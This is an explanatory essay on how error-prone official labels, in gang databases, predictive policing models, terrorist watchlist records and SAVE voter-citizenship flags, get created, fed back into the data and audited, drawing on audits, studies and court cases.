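Without opening any files, a search of the whole CalGang database found 42 people who, by their recorded birth dates, were less than a year old when an agency listed them. For 28 of them, the listed reasons included admitting to being a gang member. Somebody had probably mistyped the dates, and nobody had noticed. CalGang was supposed to delete a record after five years unless an agency added a new criterion, but mistyped dates had set the deletion of 257 people's records more than a century in the future. The agencies that ran CalGang audited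 themselves, but they had agreed to check only 330 records a year, about 0.2% of the total.

### Falsified cards and new laws in California

A source document can also be false. In 2020, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged six police officers with falsifying records, including the cards officers use to record street stops, to portray people as gang members. California's attorney general then cut off other agencies' access to the CalGang records that the Los Angeles police had entered. The charges alone don't prove that the officers falsified records. But if an officer did invent an admission and write it on a card, the entry would have passed the 2016 auditors' test, because the card and the database would agree. To catch it, an auditor would need a source that the officer did not write, such as body-camera footage or the account of the person stopped.

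People can give that account only if they know about the entry. Since 2014, California had required agencies to notify juveniles and their parents before listing the juvenile, but adults had no right to notice. Los Angeles and Santa Ana did not give proper notice for more than 70% of the 129 juvenile records the auditors checked, and the letters they sent gave too little information for a family to contest the label.

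In 2016, the legislature extended notice to adults and allowed people to ask a court to remove them from the database. In 2017, it put the state's Department of Justice in charge of CalGang and required the department to write regulations and arrange audits, much as the California State Auditor had recommended. The 2016 law helps people whose entries are false but well documented, and the 2017 law helps to find entries with no supporting documents.

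### Chicago's scattered records

Tracing a label assumes that an auditor can find the label. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department’s “Gang Database”* (2019) found that the city's police had no single gang database. Officers recorded gang membership in many separate systems. The office's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD’s Gang Database* puts the number at 18 or more forms, records and record systems. *The Chicago Reporter's Watchdog seriously flawed Chicago gang database undermines public trust in police* added that even department officials were unsure where all the data were. (The Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, was a separate programme.)

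It is therefore hard to say how many people the police had labelled. The Chicago Reporter reported 134,000 names, while a lawsuit filed in 2018 alleged up to 195,000, according to CBS News' *Inspector General Urges Overhaul Of Flawed CPD Gang Database* (2019). The police also could not easily say who used the data. In their logs, the city's school system was the third most frequent outside user, but school officials said they did not use the data. A police spokesman told The Daily Line (2019) that the same logs recorded visits to other material, such as school safety plans.

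In 2019 the department had no way to tell people it had designated them as gang members, no appeal process, no regular review of old designations and no procedure for officers to correct mistakes they discovered, whether in one system or all 18. The lack of a correction procedure matters most for anyone who might train a classifier on the records.

The department set out to build a new system. In 2021, the Inspector General reported in *OIG Finds That CPD Has Made Minimal Progress* that the police had barely begun to put it into operation and had not clearly explained its purpose. Without a clear purpose for the system, nobody can judge which errors in a gang label matter.

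### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* describes its purpose as identifying people at risk of committing gang crime or being a victim of it. Each person had a red, amber or green rating based on arrests, convictions and intelligence that included social media use, according to Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*.

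In November 2018, after a year-long investigation prompted by Amnesty International, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Matrix broke the law. One reason, as IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws* reported, was that it failed to distinguish victims from perpetrators. The two groups may need police attention for opposite reasons. The police had also shared the data too widely. An outside body that received a name from the Matrix could therefore mistake a stabbing victim for a member of the gang that attacked him. For several years, the police had not effectively overseen or audited the Matrix centrally.

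A 2018 review for London's mayor found that more than a third of the people on the Matrix were rated as posing little or no risk of committing violence. The database also covers victims, so including these people was not necessarily an error, but using it as a list of dangerous people would be.

The Metropolitan Police removed 374 people from the Gangs Matrix, and the ICO accepted that the force had complied with its enforcement notice, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*. The force stopped using the Matrix in 2024.

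### The case for keeping such lists

London's police said the Matrix had "saved lives", and the regulator did not want them to do without a database. The Information Commissioner wrote in *Information Commissioner's investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service's Gangs Matrix* (Wired-Gov, 2018) that nearly 200 gangs were operating in the city and children were being murdered on its streets. Gang members often cross the boundaries between police forces, and CalGang lets an investigator in one Californian county find out that officers in another have interviewed the same man, and get their reports.

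Some users of CalGang relied on the label itself. The auditors found at least four appeal cases that mentioned CalGang as support for an expert's opinion about whether someone was a gang member, and three agencies told them that they used it to screen people for jobs or military service. Californian officers argued that a listing did little harm because CalGang only pointed to documents and its rules forbade anyone to treat an entry as evidence. That is a good argument when the database is used as an index, since a detective who looks up the report will discover a wrong entry and lose only some time.

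Sonoma rejected the audit's findings. Its administrator said that having supervisors check every entry would delay getting it into the system, and that intelligence is of no use until it is there. An agency could avoid this delay by entering urgent information at once, marking it as unchecked and reviewing it within days. A developer could then leave the unchecked entries out of a training set.

### Eight points for Tren de Aragua

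In March 2025 the US government began using a gang label to remove people from the country without a hearing. President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) told officers to decide who was a member by filling in a form with 20 items, each worth between two and ten points.

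A Venezuelan counted as a gang member, and so as an "alien enemy", if he scored eight points or more, was at least 14, and was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Officers could also designate someone with six or seven points after consulting a supervisor and the immigration agency's lawyers. They had to consult both, whatever the score, if every point came from symbols or associates. A supervisor had to approve each designation.

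| Evidence | Points | Must the officer consult the lawyers? |
|---|---|---|
| Tattoos that denote membership, and clothing that indicates allegiance | 4 + 4 = 8 | Yes |
| Text messages with known members, and a group photo with two or more of them | 6 + 2 = 8 | No |
| A law enforcement report that names him as a member, and tattoos | 4 + 4 = 8 | No |
| An admission to an officer, or one in an intercepted message | 10 | No |

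The Independent highlighted the first route, noting that clothing with Michael Jordan logos could count. The consultation rule gave some protection there, though an officer could still go ahead after consulting. The second route had no such protection. ASISTA's *Alien Enemies Act Alert* (2025), written for immigration lawyers, objected that ordinary contact with a member was enough. This was true of text messages, because the form gave six points for discussing the gang's business "and/or" for communicating with known members. A man who shares a flat with two cousins in the gang probably texts them and appears in photographs with them, which would give him ten points solely because his cousins are members.

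The third route could count the same evidence twice. If a police force had put a man in its gang database because of his tattoos, an officer could award four points for the police report and four for the tattoos. The form let officers count another agency's designation as evidence without finding out what it was based on.

The evidence could also be old. Only one scoring category had to involve conduct or information from the past five years, and a new report about old events would qualify.

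The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended the process, citing a "litany of criteria" that officials used to make sure people qualified (Aspen Public Radio, 2025). A points system does make officers give reasons, and it lets two supervisors compare their scores for the same man. The guidance also required the Department of Homeland Security to keep all the supporting documents. An auditor with access could therefore trace each item, as the Californian auditors did, and recalculate the scores without the unsupported ones.

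### Notice, and the state of the litigation

The people designated had little chance to do this themselves. The notice officers had to serve in March 2025 stated that the person was a member of Tren de Aragua and was "not entitled to a hearing, appeal, or judicial review". It did not list the items on which he had scored points. That month the government flew planeloads of Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador.

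On 7 April the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the government keep using the act, as KNST AM 790's *Supreme Court Allows Trump To Deport Migrants Under Alien Enemies Act* (2025) reported. But it required officials to give people notice in time to file for habeas corpus, which asks a judge to rule on whether a person's detention is lawful. Four days later the Department of Justice issued new guidance. Officers now had to read the notice aloud in a language the person understood, leave a copy and allow a "reasonable" time to go to court. The new notice dropped the sentence about having no right to judicial review. It mentioned a phone call but not habeas corpus, and still gave no reasons for the designation.

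Within days the Court stepped in again, while officials were putting detainees on buses to the airport, according to Techdirt's *Supreme Court Pumps The Brakes On Trump’s Use Of The Alien* (2025). On 16 May it held that about a day's notice, with no information on how to challenge the removal, was not enough. People on the No Fly List can ask for an unclassified summary of the case against them, but a Venezuelan who received a removal notice first had to find a lawyer and file a federal case. ASISTA expected that most would not manage this.

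The courts have since dealt mostly with other questions. On 13 August 2026 the full federal appeals court in New Orleans dismissed the main challenge to the use of the act because the government had already deported the three plaintiffs, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026). Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act* reported that the government had deported them without invoking the act. The court therefore did not decide whether the act applies to a gang or whether the three men belonged to one.

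In February 2026, Judge James Boasberg in Washington ordered the government to arrange and pay for the return of some of the men it had sent to El Salvador, so that they could contest their removal. The government appealed, and at the hearing on 25 September two of the three judges seemed sceptical, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants deported* (2026). One pointed out that El Salvador had already released the men to Venezuela, and that release is all habeas corpus normally provides. The men's lawyer, Lee Gelernt of the American Civil Liberties Union, answered that the government conceded it had given them no due process, and that being freed in the country they had fled did not make up for that lack. The judges did not say when they would rule.

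## Predictive policing and the feedback from decisions to labels

Police records are used to label places as well as people. The most common kind of predictive policing software divides a city into small squares, learns from past incidents where crime has occurred, and recommends where officers should patrol next. Each square's label is the number of crimes police recorded there, which the developer treats as the number that occurred.

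An incident can enter police records because somebody reported it or because an officer came across it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls the second kind discovered incidents. Officers can discover incidents only where they go. If two streets have the same amount of drug dealing but officers spend more time on one, that street will have more recorded drug crime. The software will then send more patrols there, and the incidents they record will become its next labels.

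### Drug crime in Oakland

To measure how far police records depart from actual crime, a researcher needs an estimate of crime that did not come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, made one for drug use in Oakland, California. They combined a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents matching the city's demographics, with a 2011 national health survey that asked people about their drug use. They then estimated the number of drug users in each square on a map of the city.

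In the police records, drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Estimated drug use, by contrast, was spread across the city and varied mainly with each square's population.

Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm that PredPol, a large vendor of such software, had published. Its designers adapted it from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks:

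predicted crime rate = background rate + a boost from each recent crime, which fades with time

For every day of 2011, the researchers noted which squares the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate. Estimated drug use was similar in these groups. It was slightly higher among white residents, at just over 15%, according to an American Mathematical Society article about the study.

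So far, the simulated patrols had not changed the records, so there was no feedback. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The predicted rates in the targeted squares rose further and further above those elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the feedback but not how strong it would be in a real city.

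The police had no part in the health survey, so it is independent evidence, but it is not fully comparable with police records. The survey was national and measured drug use, while police records of drug crime can also include selling. If dealers work openly in a few neighbourhoods, arrests will cluster there even when people use drugs everywhere. That could explain part of the 200-fold difference, though probably not all of it.

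Some readers objected that PredPol's software learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the article had simplified its wording, and that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The distinction between reports and arrests may matter little for drug offences, because drug use seldom has a victim who would call the police.

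PredPol offered a better defence in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, saying that it does not predict drug crimes because "these can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods". PredPol thereby accepted Lum and Isaac's main point about drug records and denied only that it uses them. The Markup (2021) also noted that their study did not use any predictions PredPol had supplied to a police force.

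### Two areas with equal crime

Ensign and colleagues asked whether such a system could ever learn the true crime rates. They used an urn model, in which each ball of one colour stands for a recorded crime in area A and each ball of another colour for one in area B. Each day a single officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the corresponding area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

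Suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, and that the officer has the same chance of discovering a crime in either area. The next discovery has a 60% chance of being in A, which would make the record 61 to 40, and a 40% chance of being in B, which would make it 60 to 41. A's expected share of the record is then

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 60%

The same reasoning applies to every later discovery, so the expected split stays at 60 to 40 however much data arrives. The officer cannot learn from the data that the areas are equal, because A produces 60% of the discoveries when it gets 60% of the visits.

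In any one city, chance will shift the split before it settles. Starting from 60 and 40, A's final share would most likely be between 50% and 69%. If the urn had started with only 6 and 4 balls, a few early chance discoveries would matter more, and A could easily end up with 30% to 86%. An officer who ignored the record and chose an area each morning by tossing a fair coin would eventually find that the areas have equal crime.

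When crime is equal in both areas, the loop preserves the original bias but does not tend to increase it. The distortion is worse when crime is unequal. Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B will approach 100%. They consider an allocation good if patrols are proportional to crime, which would give B about 52%. B's share grows past 52% because B gains records slightly faster than its share of patrols alone would explain, the extra records bring more patrols, and nothing stops the process.

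That proof concerns the very long run. If the record began at 60 to 40 in A's favour, it would have to grow to roughly 7,000 incidents before B had as many as A. One officer making one visit a day would need nearly 180 years to record that many. For areas with similar crime rates, an overseer should therefore worry more about bias in the original records than about runaway feedback.

The feedback loop runs much faster when the areas' rates differ more and old records drop out, as they do in PredPol's software. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, giving each record a 1% chance of being removed each day. One area had 57% of the pair's estimated drug use, and its share of patrols rose towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

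### Giving less weight to expected discoveries

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some discovered incidents, and to discard more of them where patrols were more likely. When an officer finds a crime in A, the department adds it to the record with a probability equal to B's current share of patrols, and the reverse for a crime in B. Over 100 days with equal crime, the numbers would on average be:

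| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes discovered, at one in ten visits | 6 | 4 |
| Probability of keeping each one | 40% | 60% |
| Crimes added to the record | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Both areas now gain records at the same rate, so new data gradually dilute the original 60 to 40 split. If B's discovery rate were 11%, it would gain 2.64 records for every 2.4 in A, which is the right ratio. A department could instead keep every incident and weight each one by 1 divided by the probability that a patrol was sent to that area. Survey researchers use a similar method when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

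The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a police force could apply it to a commercial product without seeing the code. In simulations of PredPol's algorithm, uncorrected patrol rates swung widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the right level. Corrected rates still fluctuated, but around the right level.

The correction depends on two conditions that a real department might not meet. First, someone must have recorded how likely each area was to get a patrol on the day of each discovery, and few crime reports would contain this form of label provenance. Second, officers must be equally likely to notice and record a given offence wherever they are. If they search more people per visit in A, the corrected data will still show more crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might stop working if recorded rates do not follow true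 crime rates.

### Victims' reports and the Los Angeles experiment

A burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so reported crime depends less on where police patrol than the crime officers discover themselves. Adding reports to the data weakens the feedback loop considerably. When reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive would send about 60% of patrols to the busier of the two Oakland areas. That is slightly above the correct 57%, whereas using discovered incidents alone would send 100% there. But they assume that people everywhere report crime at the true rate. Lum and Isaac point out that reporting depends on how much a community trusts the police, so reports are biased too.

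The main field evidence against the feedback loop comes from a system that used reported crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day was randomly assigned to have its boxes picked by either the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

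The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to more crime in the algorithm's boxes, because arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

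The Markup points out that PredPol's founders carried out this research. The random assignment still makes it a good test of whether the algorithm led to more racially skewed arrests than an analyst did, and it found no sign of that. It is a much weaker test of the feedback loop, because the analysts also worked from police information and both maps could have sent officers to the same over-patrolled neighbourhoods. The extra arrests in the algorithm's boxes also could not have influenced later predictions, since the algorithm did not learn from arrests.

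Brantingham and colleagues say their results cannot show whether the arrests were biased in the first place, and that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests, discretionary offences or personal information. They largely agree with Lum and Isaac on that point. Feedback is a much smaller risk for a force that predicts burglaries from victims' calls than for one that predicts drug crime from its officers' own discoveries.

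### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police used arrests and personal information to predict which people would be involved in shootings. In late 2013 a commander paid an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit any crimes. Lum and Isaac recount that McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the Strategic Subject List, which became known as the "heat list".

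Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated that first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The model estimated a person's risk of being murdered. It counted how many people arrested with him later became homicide victims, and how many victims had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with him. The label was sound because a homicide is an observed event and patrolling a street does not create one. The features were less sound because they linked two people only if police had arrested them together.

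The March 2013 list had 426 names. Saunders and colleagues compared the people on it with others who had similar scores and arrest histories but were not listed. Over the next year, listed people were neither more nor less likely to be victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

One possible reason is that officers treated the list as a set of leads when they had a shooting to solve. The department had given district commanders little guidance on how to use the list, and most districts simply told officers to contact the people on it. But the listed people may also have been more dangerous than the comparison group in ways the data did not capture. Police staff had adjusted the list using police intelligence, so they may have added people they already suspected. Saunders and colleagues could match the groups on recorded history but not on that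 intelligence.

Later versions made it easier for a feedback loop to form. By the time of the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the models predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning a victim or an offender in a shooting. The department probably identified offenders by whom it had arrested, in which case arrests had become part of the label. Arrests were also among the features, as was being a shooting victim. The fifth version also used gang affiliation, which came from records the department could not reliably correct.

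Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest was for speeding, and by July 2018 399,412 people had one. Gunshot victims who had never been arrested could not receive a score. Arrests counted even when prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. People whom officers visited because of their scores could face harsher charges if they were arrested again. From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, which prosecutors and other agencies could read.

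Some police officers also misunderstood whom the scores covered. In the department's data, 16.3% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members. One district commander said about 95% were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said everyone with a score was a gang member. An officer who believed this would take any score to mean that the person was in a gang.

A full loop would run from a score to an arrest and from that arrest to a higher score. Saunders and colleagues found evidence for the first step, though its cause is uncertain, and the Inspector General confirmed that arrests raised scores. Nobody measured the whole cycle, and neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions two to five. The loop could not have operated between August 2016 and January 2019, because the department did not update the scores. During that period, a person's score could neither rise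 after a new arrest nor fall if they stayed out of trouble.

*Patrolling the Future* (2020), a Duke University undergraduate thesis, found that people eligible for the pilot list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges. This hints that officers may have been arresting listed people on weaker evidence, and those arrests would still have counted under the scoring rules. The effect came from people with earlier drug arrests, so it may not apply to the rest of the list.

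The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019. The Inspector General recommended that any successor treat arrests that led to a conviction differently from those that did not.

### Whether watchlists have the same structure

A watchlist also directs official attention and then collects what that attention finds. When police call the screening centre about a driver who may be on the US terrorist watchlist, the information they provide can go into his record. GAO examined this process in a January 2026 report on state and local police. Some links in a possible loop are well documented, while others are only inferences:

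| Possible link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Listing someone leads to reports about him | Documented | 2,198 state, local and tribal agencies reported confirmed matches in fiscal years 2019 to 2024 |
| Reports change his record | Documented | The FBI says it uses information from encounters to update records |
| Reports lead other agencies to look for more | Documented in some places | Seven of nine fusion centres that GAO interviewed search several databases after a match |
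| People found with him are listed too | Inferred | The rules allow some associates to be listed, but GAO does not say how many entries began with an encounter |
| Repeated encounters make officials keep him on the list | Inferred | GAO does not report how reviewers weigh encounters |

Fusion centres are state-run offices that pool information about threats. After a match, they may receive the listed person's name, details of his vehicle and the reason police stopped him, such as a traffic violation.

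Most of this information concerns who and where the person is, and a new address or number plate does not make him more likely to be a terrorist. Encounters can also help a person who should not be on the list, for example by showing that he lives an ordinary life. GAO regards more complete reporting as a way to make records more accurate, which is surely right for identifying details.

But as with the extra criteria in CalGang, a longer record does not necessarily make the case against someone stronger. If a developer used the number of recorded encounters to predict who belongs on the watchlist, the predictions would match existing listings extremely well, because the centre confirms encounters only with people already listed. The number would contain almost no information about which unlisted people are threats.

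Even for listed people, the number of recorded encounters depends partly on whether police call to report them. In 12 of GAO's 26 interviews, officials said their officers did not consistently report encounters when they should, and in nine they believed officers did. Some officers did not know what the watchlist was for, were too busy, or missed the instruction to call among the other information on the screen. The interviews covered four states and can't be generalized to the whole country. State and local police account for only about 5% of confirmed encounters, so these gaps affect a small part of the data.

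Unreported encounters make the feedback loop harder to correct. The method that Ensign and colleagues propose requires knowing how likely each incident was to be recorded, and the screening centre does not know this for encounters with the police. A unit there used to sample the alerts police had received and check whether anyone had called the centre, but it closed about five years before GAO's review. The FBI told GAO that measuring the full extent of unreported encounters would not be feasible. It agreed to seek better information, which could come from surveys or from matching alerts with calls in a sample of police forces.

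No such correction is possible for people who are not on the list. In the urn model, area B gets fewer patrols than area A but still gets some, so each discovery there can be given more weight. An unlisted driver cannot produce a confirmed watchlist encounter, so there are no observations to weight. Random checks, which airports already carry out, would at least select people independently of the list, although searching a bag will rarely reveal whether its owner is a terrorist.

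## Citizenship flags that can be checked against documents

A passport or naturalisation certificate will usually settle whether someone is a US citizen, whereas searching a traveller's bag rarely shows whether he is a terrorist. Since 2025 the US government has helped states search their voter rolls for noncitizens, and some of the people it flagged have responded with these documents. The main tool is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE).

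SAVE looks a voter up in government databases and returns the citizenship status it finds there. It is not a model trained on labelled examples, but officials act on its flags much as they would on a classifier's. Because citizenship has a definite answer, outsiders have been able to count some of its errors.

### How a naturalised citizen gets flagged

Agencies used to consult SAVE mostly to check immigrants' eligibility for public benefits. Election officials could look up only one voter at a time, for a fee, and needed the voter's DHS immigration number, which registration forms have no field for. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS branch that runs SAVE, added Social Security records and let states upload whole voter rolls. A USCIS official said the agency had tested and deployed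 the new version in two weeks, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune (2026) and ProPublica.

A search starts with the Social Security Administration's record of a person's citizenship. If that record lists the person as a noncitizen, DHS checks other databases for newer information. Suppose a woman moves to Texas in 2010 as a permanent resident and gets a Social Security number, and her record correctly lists her as a noncitizen. In 2019 she becomes a citizen and registers to vote, but nobody updates the Social Security record. DHS has its own record of her naturalisation, but finding it can require her immigration number, which SAVE cannot always locate. If no other database shows the change, her name goes on the list.

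This label is out of date. Many noncitizens become citizens, but few citizens lose their citizenship, so an old record is much more likely to wrongly flag a citizen than to miss a noncitizen. Nearly all the citizens wrongly flagged will be people born abroad.

Missouri's election integrity director asked USCIS why SAVE had identified a voter as a noncitizen in October 2025 and as a citizen in a later search. The agency replied that DHS had gained access to passport data between the two searches. USCIS had to correct results it had sent to at least five states.

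### What states and counties found

In 2019, Texas used state data to look for noncitizens on its voter rolls. It gave up after the method was found to have misidentified thousands of citizens, many of them naturalised. In 2025, the state began using the federal SAVE database. By 23 May it had tried to check at least 1,657 records, and nearly 300 of the searches returned errors, according to The Texas Tribune's *As Texas embraces federal immigration database to verify voter citizenship* (2025). By September it had uploaded its whole roll of more than 18 million voters, and in October it announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens.

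The secretary of state's office sent the names to counties to investigate. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica surveyed the 177 counties with flagged voters and got usable data from 97. In those counties, more than 5% of the flagged voters proved to be citizens. The true share is probably higher, because the 5% includes only people whose citizenship somebody had established. Results for individual counties, including two in Missouri, varied widely:

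| County | Voters flagged | Found to be citizens, or no longer flagged | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14 who had said they were not citizens, and 58 unresolved |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 | 86 |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Duval, Texas | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 33 |
| St. Louis, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 133 |

Some of the variation comes from how officials checked. Travis County's 11 are people who had already proved their citizenship to the Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licences. The Missouri figures measure how much the lists shrank after the state revised them in January 2026. Boone County's clerk, Brianna Lennon, had doubted the first list as soon as she looked up the second person on it, because one of her staff had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony.

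In Denton County, the 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway. SAVE was right about them. How accurate it was overall depends on what one assumes about the 58 people whose status the county could not establish:

| Assumption about the 58 | Noncitizens among those counted | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 14 of 26 | 54% |
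| All are noncitizens | 72 of 84 | 86% |
| All are citizens | 14 of 84 | 17% |

The 54% isn't a safe middle estimate, because the 26 resolved cases were the easiest to resolve. The county could narrow the range by picking 20 of the 58 at random and searching for their passports and naturalisation records.

The state could have done much of this checking before it sent out the lists. According to Votebeat's *Texas secretary of state raised concerns about the federal tool* (2026), hundreds of the flagged Texans had registered through the Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies. That does not prove they are all citizens, since some flagged voters told clerks that they had misunderstood the eligibility questions when getting a licence. The secretary of state's office later asked the department to compare its records with the list, and found discrepancies.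 As of July 2026, nine months after the announcement, the office had not sent the results to the counties.

### The case for the checks

States generally require new voters to declare under penalty of perjury that they are citizens, but not to prove it, so officials who want to enforce the law need some way to check citizenship. USCIS has said that its SAVE tool "is doing exactly what it is supposed to do", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, acknowledged that it cannot always find the latest information on people born abroad. He argued that SAVE confirms citizenship where it can, and that states must decide what to do about everyone else.

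Some noncitizens register to vote, often because of officials' mistakes. New Jersey's governor said about 6,600 people who had identified themselves as noncitizens were registered to vote between June 2023 and June 2024, and that 400 of them voted. She blamed a software error, Law&Crime reported. Other states' figures are less certain. Louisiana found 79 likely noncitizens who had voted since the 1980s, Tennessee referred 42 potential noncitizen voters to the FBI, and Indiana said it had found at least 21. Alabama's secretary of state claimed 186 registered noncitizens, 25 of whom had voted, but StateScoop reported that critics doubted the data.

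All of these numbers are small compared with the voter rolls. Seven states with about 35 million registered voters reported that SAVE had identified roughly 4,200 noncitizens, or one voter in 8,300. If half of those 4,200 were really citizens, SAVE's precision would be only 50%, but it would still be right about more than 99.99% of voters, not counting any noncitizens it missed.

Votebeat reported that a federal judge blocked the overhaul of SAVE in June 2026, ruling that it violated privacy and voting rights, and that the government paused some of the new features to comply. In September the Supreme Court revived the overhaul, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The vote was six to three, CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reported, and the decision is temporary.

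### The California list

In October 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had compared California's voter registration data with federal citizenship records and found more than 20,000 suspected noncitizens. It wanted the state to set their ballots aside in the November midterms until someone verified their citizenship. A federal judge considered appointing a special master, a neutral person who would evaluate the claims for the court, according to the Associated Press' *Special master could evaluate Justice Department's claims of noncitizens* (2026).

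The first outside analysis came from an immigrant rights group that was suing the government in *Trujillo v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. Judge James Boasberg gave the group access to the list on Friday 30 October. *Another judge blocks DOJ ballot demands in California* (Pantazi, 2026) reports that by Saturday the group's experts had found 22 of its members on the list, all known US citizens, and another 66 who were almost certainly listed. The group could do this in a day because it already knew its members' citizenship. The 88 people make up 0.4% of the list, but this is a minimum rather than an estimate of the error rate, because the group could not check strangers in the same way.

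The analysis also indicated that thousands more citizens were on the list and that more than 40% of the names were not in the state's voter file, according to PBS News' *More than 40% of names on DOJ list of alleged noncitizens* (2026). The missing names cast doubt on the department's claim that those people were registered voters, unless the two sides used different versions of the file or matched names differently. They do not show that those people are citizens.

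The Justice Department defended the list as accurate and suggested that Judge Boasberg consider contempt proceedings. He had allowed the plaintiffs to use the data only to show that they had a right to sue, and the department argued that general findings about errors were irrelevant to that question. ABC News' *Justice Department urges sanctions for database analysis* (2026) reported that the University of California, Los Angeles, project that did the analysis said it had followed the judge's orders. On 2 November, Boasberg found the plaintiffs' expert credible and barred the government from using such lists to demand that California set ballots aside. He ruled mainly on the constitutional ground that the executive branch does not set election rules. The government may still compile lists and investigate illegal voting.

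Judge Trina Thompson held a hearing in a separate case in San Francisco the same day. She had temporarily barred the Justice Department from demanding that election offices separate suspected noncitizens' ballots and from threatening the offices with legal action. Kenneth Kao, a lawyer for the department, accepted a criticism of the lists as a "fair statement", but reports differ on what the criticism was. Talking Points Memo's *Judge Forces DOJ Lawyer to Admit That 'Noncitizen' Lists Have* describes it as a "high error rate", while in Raw Story's *'Game over'* (2026), Kao agreed that the risk of the list containing mistakes was high. A list of 20,000 names with an error rate of only 1% would contain 200 mistakes, so a high risk of mistakes doesn't imply a high error rate. The analysis in *Trujillo* is better evidence than either version of Kao's answer because it identified particular people.

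Two days earlier, another government lawyer, Elizabeth Shapiro, had told Judge Tanya Chutkan that she could not deny the government had made mistakes, but that it was not trying to make them. Hutzler (2026) reported in *Federal judge questions DOJ voter 'purge' targeting minorities right before election* that Shapiro defended the lists as a way to protect the integrity of elections. Chutkan then barred the government from sending such lists to election officials, but it could still answer individual SAVE queries and prosecute crimes, according to *Trump's DOJ Blocked From Sending 'Noncitizen' Voter Lists* (Matthews, 2026). The evening before the election, the Supreme Court rejected the government's request to have the California ballots set aside.

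### Who has to prove it

Sofia Minotti, a naturalised citizen born in Argentina, was one of the 12 people in Denton County who proved their citizenship, and she stayed on the rolls. Unlike Saad bin Khalid, who could only deny a vague accusation when he challenged his No Fly listing, she could end her dispute with a document. She still objected to having to prove her citizenship when she had followed the law.

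Each office left the checking to somebody else. USCIS said that states should decide what to do with its results. The Texas secretary of state's office said it was not an investigative agency and passed the names to the counties. Some counties did not know how to investigate, so they sent letters demanding proof of citizenship. A voter could therefore be the first person to look at a document. In April 2026, the secretary of state, Jane Nelson, told USCIS that her office urges counties to use all available sources. But the office had not directed them to the licence department's records when it sent the lists.

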